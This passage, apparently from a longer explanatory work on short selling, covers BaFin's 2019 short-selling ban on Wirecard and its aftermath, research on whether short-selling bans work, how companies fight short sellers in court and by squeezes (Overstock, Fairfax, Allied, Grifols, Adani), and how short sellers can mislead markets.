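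BaFin had another reason for the ban, which it did not publish. Munich prosecutors had passed on a claim from Wirecard's side that Bloomberg journalists were demanding several million euros from the company in return for not joining in the hostile coverage. Nobody has produced evidence for this, and it seems to have been an invention, but it carried more weight with BaFin coming from prosecutors than it would have coming from Wirecard. A BaFin witness, Marie Christine Geilfus, told a parliamentary inquiry that she had heard about a conversation in which the prosecutors described a short-selling ban as more targeted than halting trade in the shares altogether (Bundestag's *Endgültiges Protokoll (Bandabschrift) 19/28* (2021)).

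ESMA had 24 hours to give its opinion on the ban, and it agreed with BaFin. The main evidence in its *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019) is the timing of events. Articles appeared, the price fell within minutes, short positions grew, and something similar had happened in 2008 and 2016. ESMA thought this raised reasonable questions about a coordinated attempt to manipulate the market. It also reported that annualized volatility had risen from 49% to 99%. That means a typical daily move in the share price went from about 3% to about 6%.

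In its opinion, ESMA considered the falling price, the short positions and the volatility a threat to confidence if they had not been "caused by the release of fundamental information related to Wirecard". So the case for the ban depended on whether the FT's articles contained real news about the company. If they did, the market was working as it should when the price fell 40%. ESMA did not try to settle this question, and could hardly have done so in a day. It noted that prosecutors had opened an investigation into possible market manipulation and none into Wirecard, but this showed whom the prosecutors suspected, not whether the articles contained real news.

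Wirecard's shares rose 15% on the day of the ban. Crispin Odey, whose fund held one of the published short positions, called BaFin's step very surprising. The ban lasted its full two months and expired on 18 April (BaFin, *Wirecard AG*, 2019).

### Complaints against the critics

On 10 April 2019, while the ban was still in force, BaFin filed a criminal complaint with Munich prosecutors against a group of short sellers and two FT journalists, McCrum and Stefania Palma, on suspicion of market manipulation. The newspaper had already rejected the accusation as baseless in February, when prosecutors began investigating one of its journalists.

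Wirecard also acted against its critics. Earl has said that private investigators followed him and that hackers targeted his email. In June 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a hacking-for-hire operation that had targeted journalists and short sellers investigating Wirecard, but it did not establish who had ordered the hacking. In the summer of 2019 investigators working in Wirecard's interest secretly recorded a London investor who appeared to boast that he knew when an FT article was coming. Wirecard presented the recording as proof of collusion. The FT asked an outside law firm to investigate, and it found no evidence that FT reporters had colluded.

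Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, ten weeks after Wirecard's insolvency. According to Talking Biz News, they concluded that the articles "are basically correct" and, given what the journalists could have known at the time, neither false nor misleading. They had found no direct contact between the journalists and short sellers. BaFin said it had no objection to the decision but that its complaint against the short sellers was still open.

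### Three partners and 34 customers

While BaFin was preparing its complaint, the FT had moved on from its Singapore reporting to Wirecard's partner companies. Wirecard said that in countries where it lacked a licence, these partners processed payments for customers it had found and paid it a commission. On 24 April 2019 the newspaper reported that three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, had supplied 95% of Wirecard's operating profit in 2016. When reporters visited partners' addresses in Dubai and the Philippines, they found the offices did not exist or were tiny. The next day Wirecard published its 2018 accounts with EY's approval.

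In October the FT published internal documents that listed 34 customers whose payments had supposedly gone through the Dubai partner, Al Alam. Eight had gone out of business before the period in question, and another 15 told the newspaper that they had never heard of Al Alam. So at least 23 of the 34 could not have been what Wirecard claimed. The reporters found this out by asking the customers, much as the Wall Street Journal had done with Lernout & Hauspie.

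The commissions from these partners supposedly went into accounts in Asia that a trustee managed for Wirecard, so an invented bank balance matched the invented profits. An outsider who compared Wirecard's profit with its cash would have found nothing wrong. In December 2019 the FT did question Wirecard's accounting, arguing that it should not have counted €334 million in trustee accounts as cash, but the newspaper did not say that the money was fictitious.

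### KPMG's special audit

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate the accusations. FREP, which was examining the 2018 accounts, decided to wait for the result. On 12 March 2020 Wirecard announced that KPMG had so far found no sign of manipulated accounts. The full report came out at the end of April, and Wirecard again claimed that it contained nothing incriminating.

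But KPMG had been unable to confirm that the money in the trustee accounts existed. Matthias Hauer, a member of parliament, later told his colleagues that anyone could read on page 16 of KPMG's report that about €1 billion was missing (Hauer (2020), in *Rede zum Fall Wirecard am 02.07.2020*). The share price collapsed. BaFin then opened a market manipulation inquiry into Wirecard's announcements about KPMG, and on 2 June it filed a criminal complaint. FREP's examination of Wirecard's accounts moved more slowly. BaFin checked twice in May whether it should take over the examination, and both times saw no substantial reason to doubt FREP's work.

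EY told Wirecard about the forged bank confirmations on 16 June 2020, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June. The insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has never found a trace of the missing €1.9 billion, according to dpa's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026), which gives the sum as €1.7 billion.

### How good was BaFin's case?

In February 2019, BaFin had reasons to suspect the short sellers that are easy to overlook now that the outcome is known. It knew that two earlier critics of Wirecard had hidden their bets, and prosecutors had told it about an extortion attempt. EY had approved the company's accounts every year. The trades also deserved scrutiny because someone who knows that a damaging article is about to appear can make a large profit by going short the day before. BaFin also sought a check on Wirecard itself, asking FREP on the Friday before the ban to examine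 the company's accounts for the first half of 2018.

Suspicious trades were weak grounds for the ban. According to ESMA's figures, short positions rose most steeply from 7 February, after the first two articles had appeared. BaFin saw a significant increase only from 1 February, two days after the price began to fall. Traders seem much more likely to have been reacting to bad news than causing the fall, although BaFin could not see every small position, since investors only had to report those of 0.2% or more.

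The events of 2008 and 2016, which ESMA treated as a reason for suspicion in 2019, were also weaker precedents than they sounded. The only link between them was that somebody had accused Wirecard, bet against it and come under investigation. ESMA's opinion does not mention that British officials had told the Munich prosecutors two years earlier that the evidence about 2016 was not enough for a search warrant. If an investigation of one critic counts as evidence against the next, a company that complains often enough will eventually look like the victim of a campaign.

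Even if some traders had been manipulating the price, the ban would not have caught them, and BaFin could investigate their trades without it. The ban also blocked new short positions by anyone who had read the FT's articles and honestly thought the shares were worth less. The German politician Fabio De Masi told Reuters that many small investors had believed BaFin. Anyone who bought shares on the evening of the ban, at about €114 each, and kept them lost almost all of that money.

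In its November 2020 review, ESMA severely criticised the supervision of Wirecard's accounts. FREP had ignored the accusations in the international press when it chose which companies to examine between 2016 and 2018, and BaFin had not asked it to look. The BaFin team responsible for accounts did not know about some of the relevant articles, even some that were followed by sharp falls in Wirecard's share price. FREP and BaFin did not widen their examination to the Asian partners until 30 October 2019, seven months after the FT first questioned whether that business was real. Some members of the team that investigated market abuse had been trading Wirecard's shares. ESMA also found that BaFin's frequent, detailed reports to the finance ministry increased the risk of political influence, though it saw no concrete evidence of any.

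ESMA's review did not assess the ban. It was limited to financial reporting and mentioned short selling only as another area that might be relevant, so ESMA did not have to judge its own opinion on the ban from the year before. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investor group, objected that ESMA had not examined how BaFin dealt with the FT's warnings. That criticism is too harsh on the sections about accounts, which cover the warnings at length, but ESMA did not examine BaFin's complaint against the journalists.

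The Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, set up a committee of inquiry in October 2020. Earl, whom prosecutors had once suspected of market manipulation, told the committee that he regretted what had become of the "countless warnings" about Wirecard (Bundestag (2021)). Elisabeth Roegele, the BaFin director who had signed the order, answered questions about the ban and other matters for more than seven hours, according to SdK (2021), the association whose official had attacked Wirecard in 2008. The lawmakers presented their report in June 2021 and blamed the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, and EY for many failures of oversight (MarketBeat (2021)). Landgraf (2021), in *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus*, thinks the committee left the biggest puzzle open: how Wirecard could carry on undisturbed for years despite so many warnings.

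### Do short-selling bans work?

Mark Taylor, a trader whom Schuetze quoted on the day of the ban, said that bans elsewhere had rarely worked as intended. Economists had already reached much the same view from studying the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators around the world banned short sales of bank shares and, in some countries, of all shares.

*Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) covers 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Because the bans began and ended on different dates and covered different shares, Beber and Pagano could compare shares under a ban with shares free of one at the same time. Under a ban, the gap between a share's buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. Prices also took longer to reflect news, especially when the market was falling. The bans did not hold prices up, with the possible exception of shares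 in American financial companies.

The American exception was probably due mostly to the US government's plan to rescue the banks. In September 2008 the SEC banned most short sales of nearly 1,000 financial shares. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) found that short selling of the largest companies fell by about 77%, while trading costs and price swings within the day got much worse. Prices jumped when the ban began, but the government announced the rescue plan at almost the same time, and shares that the SEC added to the list later did not jump.

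The two papers agree on the main question but disagree about which companies suffered most. Beber and Pagano found the worst damage to trading in small companies, while Boehmer and his colleagues found it in large ones.

*Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability* (Beber, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compared banks under a ban with similar banks elsewhere, in 2008 and again in the eurozone crisis. The banks under a ban became more volatile and more likely to default, the opposite of what regulators wanted. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, six EU countries banned short selling but Germany did not. *Banning Cassandra from the Market?* (Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2020) compared shares in countries with and without bans and found that trading became harder under the bans, with no gain in price.

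All this research is about bans on many companies during a general panic. BaFin's ban covered one company in a fairly calm market, and nobody can tell from a single case what the price would have done without the ban. The 15% rise does not show that the ban worked. Some of it may have come from frightened short sellers buying back shares, and some must have come from investors who thought BaFin knew something they didn't.

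A crude calculation suggests how much that signal may have affected investors. Suppose they believed the shares were worth €167 if the FT was wrong and nothing if it was right. A price of €99 then implies that they saw a 41% chance that the FT was right, and the price of €114 after the ban implies a 32% chance. BaFin had discovered nothing new about the contracts in Singapore. It based the ban on its view of the critics, so any investors who took the ban as information about Wirecard were mistaken.

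### The trial of Markus Braun

The trial of Braun and two other former managers began in Munich in December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing revenue for years to deceive the banks that lent to Wirecard, and put the damage at €3 billion. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* says about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion. That figure was Wirecard's value at its peak, so it overstates the loss of anyone who had bought for less.

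Braun denies the charges. He says the business with the Asian partners was real and that Jan Marsalek, the board member responsible for Asia, and others stole the profits without Braun's knowledge. Marsalek fled in June 2020, and reporters have traced him to Moscow. One co-defendant, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the prosecutors' account. The other, the former chief accountant, denies taking part.

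In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that the court had found no indication that the partner business existed or that anybody had embezzled its profits. He called Braun's version speculation (dpa's *Wirecard-Prozess*). The judges have also warned that they may confiscate almost €39 million from Braun if they convict him.

Braun's lawyer, Theres Kraußlach, relies heavily on the argument that Braun could have missed the false figures because BaFin and EY did not notice them either (Söller, in *Wirecard-Prozess*). Frank Saliger, a professor of criminal law whom Söller interviewed, does not find the defence very coherent, since the insolvency administrator went through the figures and concluded that the Asian business had never existed.

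The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after 298 days of hearings by early December. finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026) says the date could slip, partly because Braun wants a whole day for his final statement. It also says acquittals are out of the question, but that is a journalist's reading of how the trial has gone.

### What Germany changed

Felix Hufeld, the head of BaFin, and Roegele lost their posts in early 2021. Over the next few months, a government witness told the Bundestag's inquiry that Germany's laws, rules and institutions had been unable to prevent such a case (Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/42* (2021)), and parliament passed a law to strengthen the integrity of financial markets. Mark Branson, who had run the Swiss regulator, took over BaFin that August.

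The law ended the arrangement in which BaFin waited for FREP, and since the start of 2022 BaFin has examined listed companies' accounts alone. It can demand information from auditors, banks and other outsiders, search offices with a judge's permission, and tell the public that it is examining a company. With these powers, BaFin could have written to the Asian banks in 2019 or asked EY whether anyone had. BaFin's staff may also no longer trade the shares of companies it supervises.

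The reforms deal with how BaFin examines companies and do much less about how it treats the people who accuse them. German courts have refused to make BaFin compensate Wirecard's shareholders, because the law obliges it to act only in the public interest, so it still owes investors nothing when it wrongly sides with a company. It can also still ban short selling in a single company, because that power comes from an EU regulation, which a German law cannot change.

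## How companies fight short sellers

Prosecutors and a regulator took Wirecard's side against its critics, but most companies have to fight with less official help. A company that thinks a short seller is lying can sue, ask the authorities to investigate, hire private detectives or make its shares hard to borrow. Honest and dishonest companies use the same methods, so investors can't easily tell from such a fight which kind of company they own.

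### Making the shares hard to borrow

A company can try to start a short squeeze by persuading its shareholders to recall the shares they have lent. Suppose short sellers have borrowed 2 million shares, and the company persuades the owners of half of them to recall theirs. The short sellers must then borrow a million shares from someone else or buy them. If 200,000 shares trade on a normal day, a million is a week's trading, and the price will probably rise.

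The economist Owen Lamont, in *Go Down Fighting* (2012), gives the example of Solv-Ex, which claimed it could extract oil cheaply from tar-laden sand. In February 1996 Solv-Ex suggested that shareholders ask their brokers for paper share certificates, since a broker can't lend shares to short sellers if the customer holds them on paper. The price rose from $24.875 to $35.375 in under three weeks. Solv-Ex also hired private investigators and sued a well-known short seller for spreading false information. It went bankrupt in 1997, and in 2000 a court ruled that it had defrauded investors.

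One company would pay a stock dividend only to shareholders who sent in their paper certificates. Another offered to lend shareholders money to repay their brokers, because US brokers can usually lend out only the shares of customers who trade on credit.

Small shareholders have little reason to stop lending their shares when a company asks, because each holds too few to affect the price. The tactic suits a company that insiders control. In April 2001, when four insiders owned 92% of GenesisIntermedia, its chief executive asked shareholders to stop lending, and the shares rose 39% in a month. Its finance chief told the Los Angeles Times that it could be "very good" for the chairman if the short sellers had to buy from him.

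### What happened to the companies that fought

Lamont searched newspapers, press releases and broadcasts for public fights between American companies and short sellers. He counted an anti-short action only when a company defended itself against short sellers or accused them of lying or breaking the law. He found 327 such actions by 266 companies between March 1977 and May 2002, and compared the companies' share returns over the following year with the market's.

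| What the company did | Actions | Average monthly return compared with the market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accused short sellers of lies or conspiracy, or threatened legal action | 175 | −2.28% |
| Sued them or asked the authorities to investigate | 101 | −2.24% |
| Tried to obstruct short selling, for instance by asking shareholders not to lend | 51 | −2.66% |
| All actions | 327 | −2.34% |

A shortfall of 2.34% a month adds up to about 25% in a year, and after three years the average shortfall was 42%. The median company did even worse than the average, so a few disasters did not cause this result. Large companies did less badly, and when Lamont weighted the companies by market value, the shortfall shrank to 1.31% a month.

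The attempted squeezes achieved little. Lamont could date 24 requests to stop lending shares, and those companies' shares beat the market by 4.6% from five trading days before the request to five days after. With so few companies, that could easily be chance. Across all the actions for which he had data, average short interest rose from about 5.5% of a company's shares six months beforehand to 10.7% two months afterwards. It then levelled off, so the companies had not driven the short sellers out.

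### Why their shares did so badly

One explanation is that managers are more likely to fight short sellers when they know their shares are overpriced. A short seller in Lamont's sample said, "The louder they scream, the better the short." An honest company has less to fear because it can wait for its next results to prove its critics wrong.

Lamont doesn't think bad news alone explains why prices fall after companies attack short sellers. If an attack only revealed bad news, investors would sell at once and the price would drop within days, but the decline took years. He concludes that obstacles to short selling kept pessimists out and the price too high, and that companies add to those obstacles when they fight short sellers.

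Lamont's figures suggest that something was keeping pessimists from shorting the shares, but they are weaker evidence that the companies' own actions were responsible. An angry press release doesn't stop anyone from borrowing shares, yet the shares did about as badly after angry statements as after lawsuits and attempted squeezes. Lamont answers that some of the companies that seemed only to complain probably took other steps that nobody reported.

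These companies' shares were also more likely than most to be expensive to borrow. Of 36 companies in Lamont's sample that first fought short sellers between April 1999 and September 2001, six were on D'Avolio's list of the most expensive shares to borrow, or one in six, compared with about one in 200 among all companies. Lamont allowed for size, valuation and recent returns, but he did not compare these companies with ones that did not fight and whose shares were equally expensive to borrow, so it is hard to say how much of the overpricing the fights caused and how much was there already.

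The companies preferred a third explanation, that short sellers had pushed their shares down with lies. Lamont replies that many of these companies turned out to be frauds. In 1989 officials of three companies told Congress that short sellers had victimised them. Prosecutors later charged the presidents of two of the three with fraud, and the SEC found that the third had made materially false statements. Lamont says later events usually prove the short sellers right in these battles, but he gives no count.

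### What a lawsuit costs a critic

A company can sue a short seller for defamation if it alleges that a false statement of fact damaged its reputation. It can sue for interference if it alleges that the short seller deliberately disrupted its dealings with others, such as customers or lenders. It can also allege a conspiracy, in which several people agreed to cause the harm, and this lets it sue funds that published nothing.

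A lawsuit can deter a short seller even if the company would lose. The short seller in the earlier example, who was 90% sure of a fraud, could expect to make about $280,000 by publishing her report. If a lawsuit would cost her $2 million to defend, a 14% chance of being sued wipes out that expected profit, even if she is certain to win in court. She would do better to bet quietly or not at all. *Short campaigns by hedge funds* similarly notes that short sellers in the United States are not legally required to reveal their positions and can avoid most of these costs by staying silent.

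### Overstock against Gradient and Rocker

In August 2005 the online retailer Overstock.com sued Gradient Analytics, which sold research on companies to subscribers, and Rocker Partners, the fund that had bet against Lernout & Hauspie. Overstock claimed that Gradient had written false, negative reports to suit hedge funds that were short Overstock's shares.

Gradient and Rocker asked the court to dismiss the suit under California's law against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation. The California Court of Appeal (2007) describes the typical SLAPP as a meritless suit whose main purpose is to discourage free speech. The critic must first show that the suit concerns the kind of speech the law protects, and the company must then present enough evidence to show that it could win.

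Gradient and Rocker passed the first test, according to HedgeWorld's *Overstock v. Rocker SLAPP Motion Fails* (2006), but Overstock passed the second. Judge Vernon Smith said that Gradient's reports, "although liberally couched in terms of opinion", implied accounting improprieties that readers could take as fact (Bloomberg's *Research Firm Fails to Get Suit Dismissed* (2006)). An appeals court agreed in May 2007, relying on a former Gradient employee's sworn statement about how the firm put negative information into its reports (ABA Journal's *Libel Suit OK'd for Financial Reports*).

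The court also decided that a company can sue under California's unfair competition law when a critic deceives its potential investors, even if the company was not deceived (The UCL Practitioner's *UCL decision from last May* (2008)). At this stage the court considered only whether Overstock would have a case if its witness was telling the truth, so the ruling did not establish that the reports were false.

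No trial tested the witness's story. Gradient settled in October 2008, said it now believed Overstock's accounting policies had followed the rules, and apologised. Rocker, which had changed its name to Copper River, paid Overstock $5 million in December 2009. But in the same month as Gradient's apology, Overstock announced that it would restate several years of accounts because of mistakes in how it had recorded refunds and credits. These were not necessarily the faults Gradient had alleged, but Overstock's figures had still been wrong.

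### Fairfax and its twelve-year lawsuit

The Canadian insurer Fairfax Financial filed a much larger suit in New Jersey in July 2006, accusing several hedge funds and others of conspiring to spread false rumours and push its share price down. The defendants included Steven Cohen's SAC Capital, Daniel Loeb's Third Point, Rocker, and Jim Chanos and his fund Kynikos. Fairfax eventually sought $8 billion, partly under New Jersey's racketeering law, which lets a successful plaintiff collect three times its damages.

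The two sides exchanged millions of pages of documents and questioned witnesses under oath about 150 times, according to a summary of the appeal, *Fairfax Financial Holdings Limited, et al. vs. S.A.C. Capital Management, L.L.C* (2017). The trial court dismissed the claims in 2011 and 2012. In April 2017, after Chanos had waited nearly eleven years for a final answer, an appeals court upheld the rulings for his and Loeb's firms. It revived some claims against SAC and several others, but not the racketeering claims (Reuters' *Fairfax Financial allowed to pursue ‘bear raid’ lawsuit against U.S. hedge fund* (2017)).

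A year later, Judge Frank DeAngelis dismissed the case against SAC on different grounds. He found no evidence that SAC had "expected or intended to cause injury in New Jersey", so he held that the state's courts had no power over it, as Institutional Investor's *New Jersey Judge Dismisses Fairfax Lawsuit Against Steve Cohen* reports. The ruling came nearly twelve years into the lawsuit and did not decide whether SAC had spread false rumours.

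Fairfax had real accounting problems, and it announced a restatement in the same week that it sued. But its problems were not on the scale of Enron's. The company survived, and its shares later rose to many times their 2006 price. Anyone who had expected it to collapse was wrong, though that doesn't make them part of a conspiracy.

### Einhorn and Allied Capital

In May 2002 David Einhorn, who runs the hedge fund Greenlight Capital, told an investment conference that Allied Capital was overstating the value of bad loans. Allied was a Washington firm that lent to and invested in private companies. Because such loans have no market price, investors had to rely on Allied's own estimates.

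Allied complained to the SEC, which opened an investigation into whether Einhorn was manipulating the share price. SEC lawyers questioned him under oath in May 2003, and one of them later became a lobbyist for Allied. In 2007, Allied admitted that someone working for it had obtained what appeared to be Einhorn's phone records.

The SEC also investigated Allied, but it took until June 2007 to find that the company had broken record-keeping rules and could not back up the values it had put on some of its investments. Allied paid no fine and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC never charged Einhorn, and in 2010 its inspector general criticised the agency for investigating him without specific evidence of wrongdoing.

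Einhorn's bet was also slow to pay off. Allied's shares cost about $26 when he spoke and more than that five years later. Allied paid dividends of over $2 a share every year, so a short seller who kept the position open would have paid more than $10 a share to the owners of the borrowed stock before the financial crisis sank the company.

### Grifols and Gotham

On 9 January 2024 the short seller Gotham City Research accused Grifols, a Spanish maker of medicines from blood plasma, of manipulating its ratio of debt to profit, partly by counting the profits of businesses it did not own. A company that owes €9 billion and makes €1.5 billion a year before interest, tax and depreciation has a ratio of 6. If €300 million of that profit belongs to somebody else, the ratio is 7.5, and lenders will see a riskier company. Grifols denied wrongdoing but lost about a third of its market value (La Nación's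 *Justicia española cita a declarar al fundador de Gotham City*).

The SEC investigated both Grifols and Gotham and took action against neither. It closed its Grifols inquiry in October 2024 without announcing penalties (The Corner's *SEC concludes investigation into Grifols over Gotham City report, no penalties announced*). A month later, it told Gotham's parent, General Industrial Partners, that it did not intend to recommend action (Bloomberg's *SEC Drops Probe Into Gotham Over Report on Grifols’ Accounts* (2024)).

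Grifols had sued in New York within weeks of the report. In May 2025 Judge Lewis Liman dismissed most of the case because he considered the disputed statements opinions. He let the suit continue over the statement that Grifols had failed to disclose a $95 million loan, which he considered a statement of fact (Perera (2025), in *Judge Trims Most, But Not All, Of Grifols Suit Over Share Price*). He also refused to let Gotham use New York's anti-SLAPP law.

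Since then the two sides have fought over evidence. Liman paused the exchange of documents in October 2026 while he considered whether the case belonged in his court. According to Infobae's *El juez de Nueva York (EE.UU.) deniega la petición de Gotham* (2026), in December he refused to extend the pause because an extension would run past the February 2027 deadline and the witnesses' memories might fade.

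In October 2025 a Spanish judge, José Luis Calama, summoned Gotham's owners, Daniel Yu and Cyrus de Weck, as suspects in a criminal investigation. The theory was that they had released biased and misleading information to push down Grifols's shares. He closed the investigation in September 2026 and dropped Gotham itself as a suspect, but has not yet decided about the owners (Segovia (2026), in *Calama cierra la instrucción del caso Grifols y desimputa a Gotham*). Spain's market regulator has begun proceedings to penalise Grifols, which the company is contesting.

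### Adani and Hindenburg

In January 2023, the American short seller Hindenburg Research accused the Indian conglomerate Adani Group of stock manipulation and accounting fraud. Adani denied the accusations, but at the lowest point its listed companies had lost about $150 billion in value.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) investigated both Adani and its critic, Hindenburg. In September 2025 it cleared Adani over payments that had passed through two private firms, Milestone Tradelinks and Rehvar Infrastructure. Hindenburg had called these payments hidden deals between related parties. IANS's *Resounding victory*, a news agency report that openly celebrates the outcome, gives SEBI's reasons. The rules at the time covered only direct deals with related parties, and SEBI refused to apply a wider 2021 definition to earlier payments. It also said that the borrowers had repaid every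 loan with interest and that it had found no evidence of diverted money.

SEBI's finding on the loans counts against Hindenburg's accusation of fraud. Its finding on related parties is narrower, since SEBI decided that the law had not required disclosure, which leaves open whether investors would have wanted to know.

SEBI's case concerns who knew about Hindenburg's Adani report in advance. According to Mint's *India regulator presses ahead against Hindenburg, others in Adani case, sources say*, SEBI said in 2024 that Hindenburg had agreed to share profits with Kingdon Capital, a New York fund, which bet against Adani through a Mauritius fund before publication. SEBI estimated that six entities gained $22.25 million and is trying to recover the money, alleging that they traded on non-public information. Hindenburg called the claims "nonsense". SEBI was still holding hearings in September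 2026 and had opposed the Mauritius fund's insolvency proceedings because it feared losing the money.

SEBI's theory matters beyond India because a small short seller may be able to afford a long investigation only if a richer fund pays for an early look at the report. Regulators who treat that arrangement as illegal trading would cut off the funding, whether or not the report is true.

SEBI is pursuing Hindenburg even though the firm no longer publishes. Its founder, Nate Anderson, announced in January 2025 that he was closing it, and said that no particular threat had led him to do so.

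### How the law protects critics

In the United States, a short seller's best defence is usually that her report was opinion. Courts protect opinions unless they imply false facts, as Smith thought Gradient's opinions did. Some states also have anti-SLAPP laws that make a company pay the costs of a weak suit. When GTX Global sued the short seller Andrew Left, a California court dismissed the suit and made GTX pay his legal fees (Internet Library). US prosecutors charged Left with fraud in an unrelated case in 2024.

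English and continental European law is less generous to critics, though the details vary from country to country.

| | United States | England | Continental Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must prove whether a factual claim is true? | Usually the company must prove it false | The critic must prove it true | Often the critic |
| When is an opinion safe? | When it implies no false facts | When the critic indicates its basis and an honest person could hold it | Courts weigh it against the company's reputation |
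| Can a court end a weak suit early? | Yes, in states with anti-SLAPP laws | A 2023 act provides for it, but only for speech about economic crime | EU countries had until May 2026 to adopt protections for civil cases with a cross-border element |

In England, companies must show serious financial loss to sue for defamation. In 2004 an English judge struck out the broker Collins Stewart's claim for more than £200 million against the Financial Times because the broker had measured its loss by the fall in its share price.

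The greater danger to short sellers in continental Europe is a criminal complaint, such as the one BaFin filed over Wirecard. The company doesn't have to pay for the case, and anti-SLAPP rules for civil suits don't protect the suspect. Careless mistakes are also riskier in the EU than in the United States. EU market abuse rules cover anyone who spreads false or misleading information about a share and should have known it was false or misleading, while a US fraud case against a short seller generally requires proof that she lied deliberately or recklessly.

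### When the company is right

Some accusations are false, and they can damage a company before anyone finds out. Allied regularly raised money by selling new shares, so a lower share price made its business more expensive to run. Insurers such as Fairfax depend on customers believing that their claims will be paid.

Ogorodniks and Sirbu (2020) examined 940 short campaigns in the United States between 2010 and 2017. In 12% of them, the price dropped sharply on the announcement and then recovered. Ogorodniks and Sirbu regard this pattern as the mark of a manipulator who spreads misleading information and profits before others realize it is misleading. But a price can also recover after a short seller makes an honest mistake, or after the company fixes the problem. They found that short sellers were well informed on average, but that investors cannot tell informed short sellers from manipulators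 in the short run.

Even if Grifols proved in court that every word of the report was false, it could never recover most of its shareholders' losses from the short sellers. Calama estimated that General Industrial Partners had made more than €9.4 million from its bet, while Ara (2025) puts the fall in Grifols's market value at €3.8 billion, about 400 times as much.

A lawsuit can at least force a critic to hand over her evidence and emails under a judge's supervision, but the company must hand over its own records too. Lamont's data don't show that companies willing to sue are more honest, since their shares did about as badly as the rest. The risk of disclosure ought to deter fraudulent companies, but they may expect to collapse, or their managers may expect to sell their shares, long before they have to produce any documents.

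An honest company can often answer a false statement of fact without going to court. If a critic says the company never disclosed a loan, it can point to the page where it did. A report that arranges true facts in a misleading way is much harder to answer, and American courts are likely to treat its conclusions as opinion.

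## When short sellers mislead the market

A company can usually answer a false accusation, but this takes hours or days, and a short seller can buy back her shares within minutes. In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old, was losing money on a short position in Emulex, a maker of networking equipment. He sent out a fake press release saying that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its profits. News services repeated the story, and the shares fell about 60% in 16 minutes. Jakob closed his short position, bought shares near the bottom and sold them after Emulex denied everything. He made about $241,000 and went to prison for 44 months. Investors who sold before the denial lost far more than he gained.

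Jakob's hoax was the simplest form of "short and distort", in which someone bets against a share and then spreads false or misleading statements to push its price down. Most complaints about short sellers concern reports that are much harder to judge than his press release.

### Why the truth matters less to someone leaving early

A short seller's chance of success is p = q × r + (1 − q) × s, where q is the chance that the company's claim is false, r is her chance of success if it is false, and s is her chance of success if it is true.

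An hour after a report appears, hardly anyone has called a customer or read the company's reply, so a well-written false report moves the price about as much as a true one. That makes r and s nearly equal. If both are 70%, p is 70% whatever q is. A short seller who plans to be out within the hour has no financial reason to find out whether her accusation is true.

Suppose a short seller shorts $1 million of shares and publishes a report accusing the company of wrongdoing, and the price then either falls or rises by 10%. If she closes her position within the hour, the chance that the price has fallen is 70% whether the report is true or false, so she can expect to make 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $100,000, or $40,000. If she has to wait three weeks, the company has time to refute a false report, and the chance that the price has fallen might drop to 30%. She would then lose $40,000 on average if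 the report is false, but still make $40,000 on average if it is true.

Short-dated options can greatly increase the profit from a quick fall in the share price. A one-week put option to sell a $100 share at $100 might cost $2. If the price falls to $92, the option is worth at least $8, so $100,000 spent on these options becomes $400,000 or more. Shorting $100,000 of the shares would have earned $8,000. If the price hasn't moved after a week, the options are worthless, so they are a poor bet unless the buyer knows when the price will move, as someone about to publish a report does.

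A fast exit isn't proof of bad faith, since a short seller with little money may not survive a squeeze if she stays in.

### Four complaints that are easy to confuse

People who accuse a short seller of misleading the market may mean quite different things.

| Complaint | What the short seller did | Is a statement about the company false? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lie | Stated something that she knew was untrue | Yes |
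| A selective report | Published true facts against the company and left out those in its favour | No |
| A quick exit | Gave her honest opinion, then dropped her bet within hours while readers thought she was keeping it | No |
| A hidden conflict | Concealed that someone with a stake in the outcome had paid her or traded ahead of the report | Not necessarily |

Selective reports do the least harm, because everyone knows that short sellers profit when the share price falls, and the company can supply the missing facts. BaFin nevertheless objected to Zatarra's report on Wirecard for being selective.

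A short seller who closes her position soon after publishing a report misleads readers about how confident she is in it. Investors who can't check an accusation may reasonably infer that its author wouldn't risk a million dollars on something she doubted. But if she risked the money for just twenty minutes, her bet shows only that she expected the report to move the price.

Readers overestimate an author's independence when the author hides a conflict of interest. In January 2009 Barry Minkow, a convicted fraudster who had become a fraud investigator, accused the American homebuilder Lennar of running something like a Ponzi scheme. He didn't disclose that a property developer in a dispute with Lennar was paying him. His accusations were also false. He pleaded guilty in 2011, was sentenced to five years in prison, and was ordered to repay $583.5 million, more than he could ever have repaid.

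### Anonymous attacks on Seeking Alpha

In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies, published from 2010 to 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website where outside contributors write about shares. On average, the target's share price fell and then sharply recovered. Mitts puts the resulting mispricing, roughly the market value lost without good reason, at more than $20.1 billion.

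That comes to about $11.7 million per attack. For a company worth $2 billion, that is 0.6% of its market value, less than many shares move on an ordinary day. An investor watching one share fall therefore could not have recognised the pattern, which is visible only across many attacks.

Pseudonymous authors might target different companies from authors who use their names, so Mitts drew on 2,900 attacks of both kinds and matched pseudonymous articles with real-name ones that had similar measurable features. He also found unusual trading in the target's options around the time of publication. His explanation is that a named author who spreads baseless rumours loses her readers, whereas a pseudonymous one can start again under a new name.

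Provocative writing could also make investors overreact, even if nobody intended to manipulate anything. Mitts replies in an appendix to his article that this would not explain why someone bought put options before the provocative piece was public.

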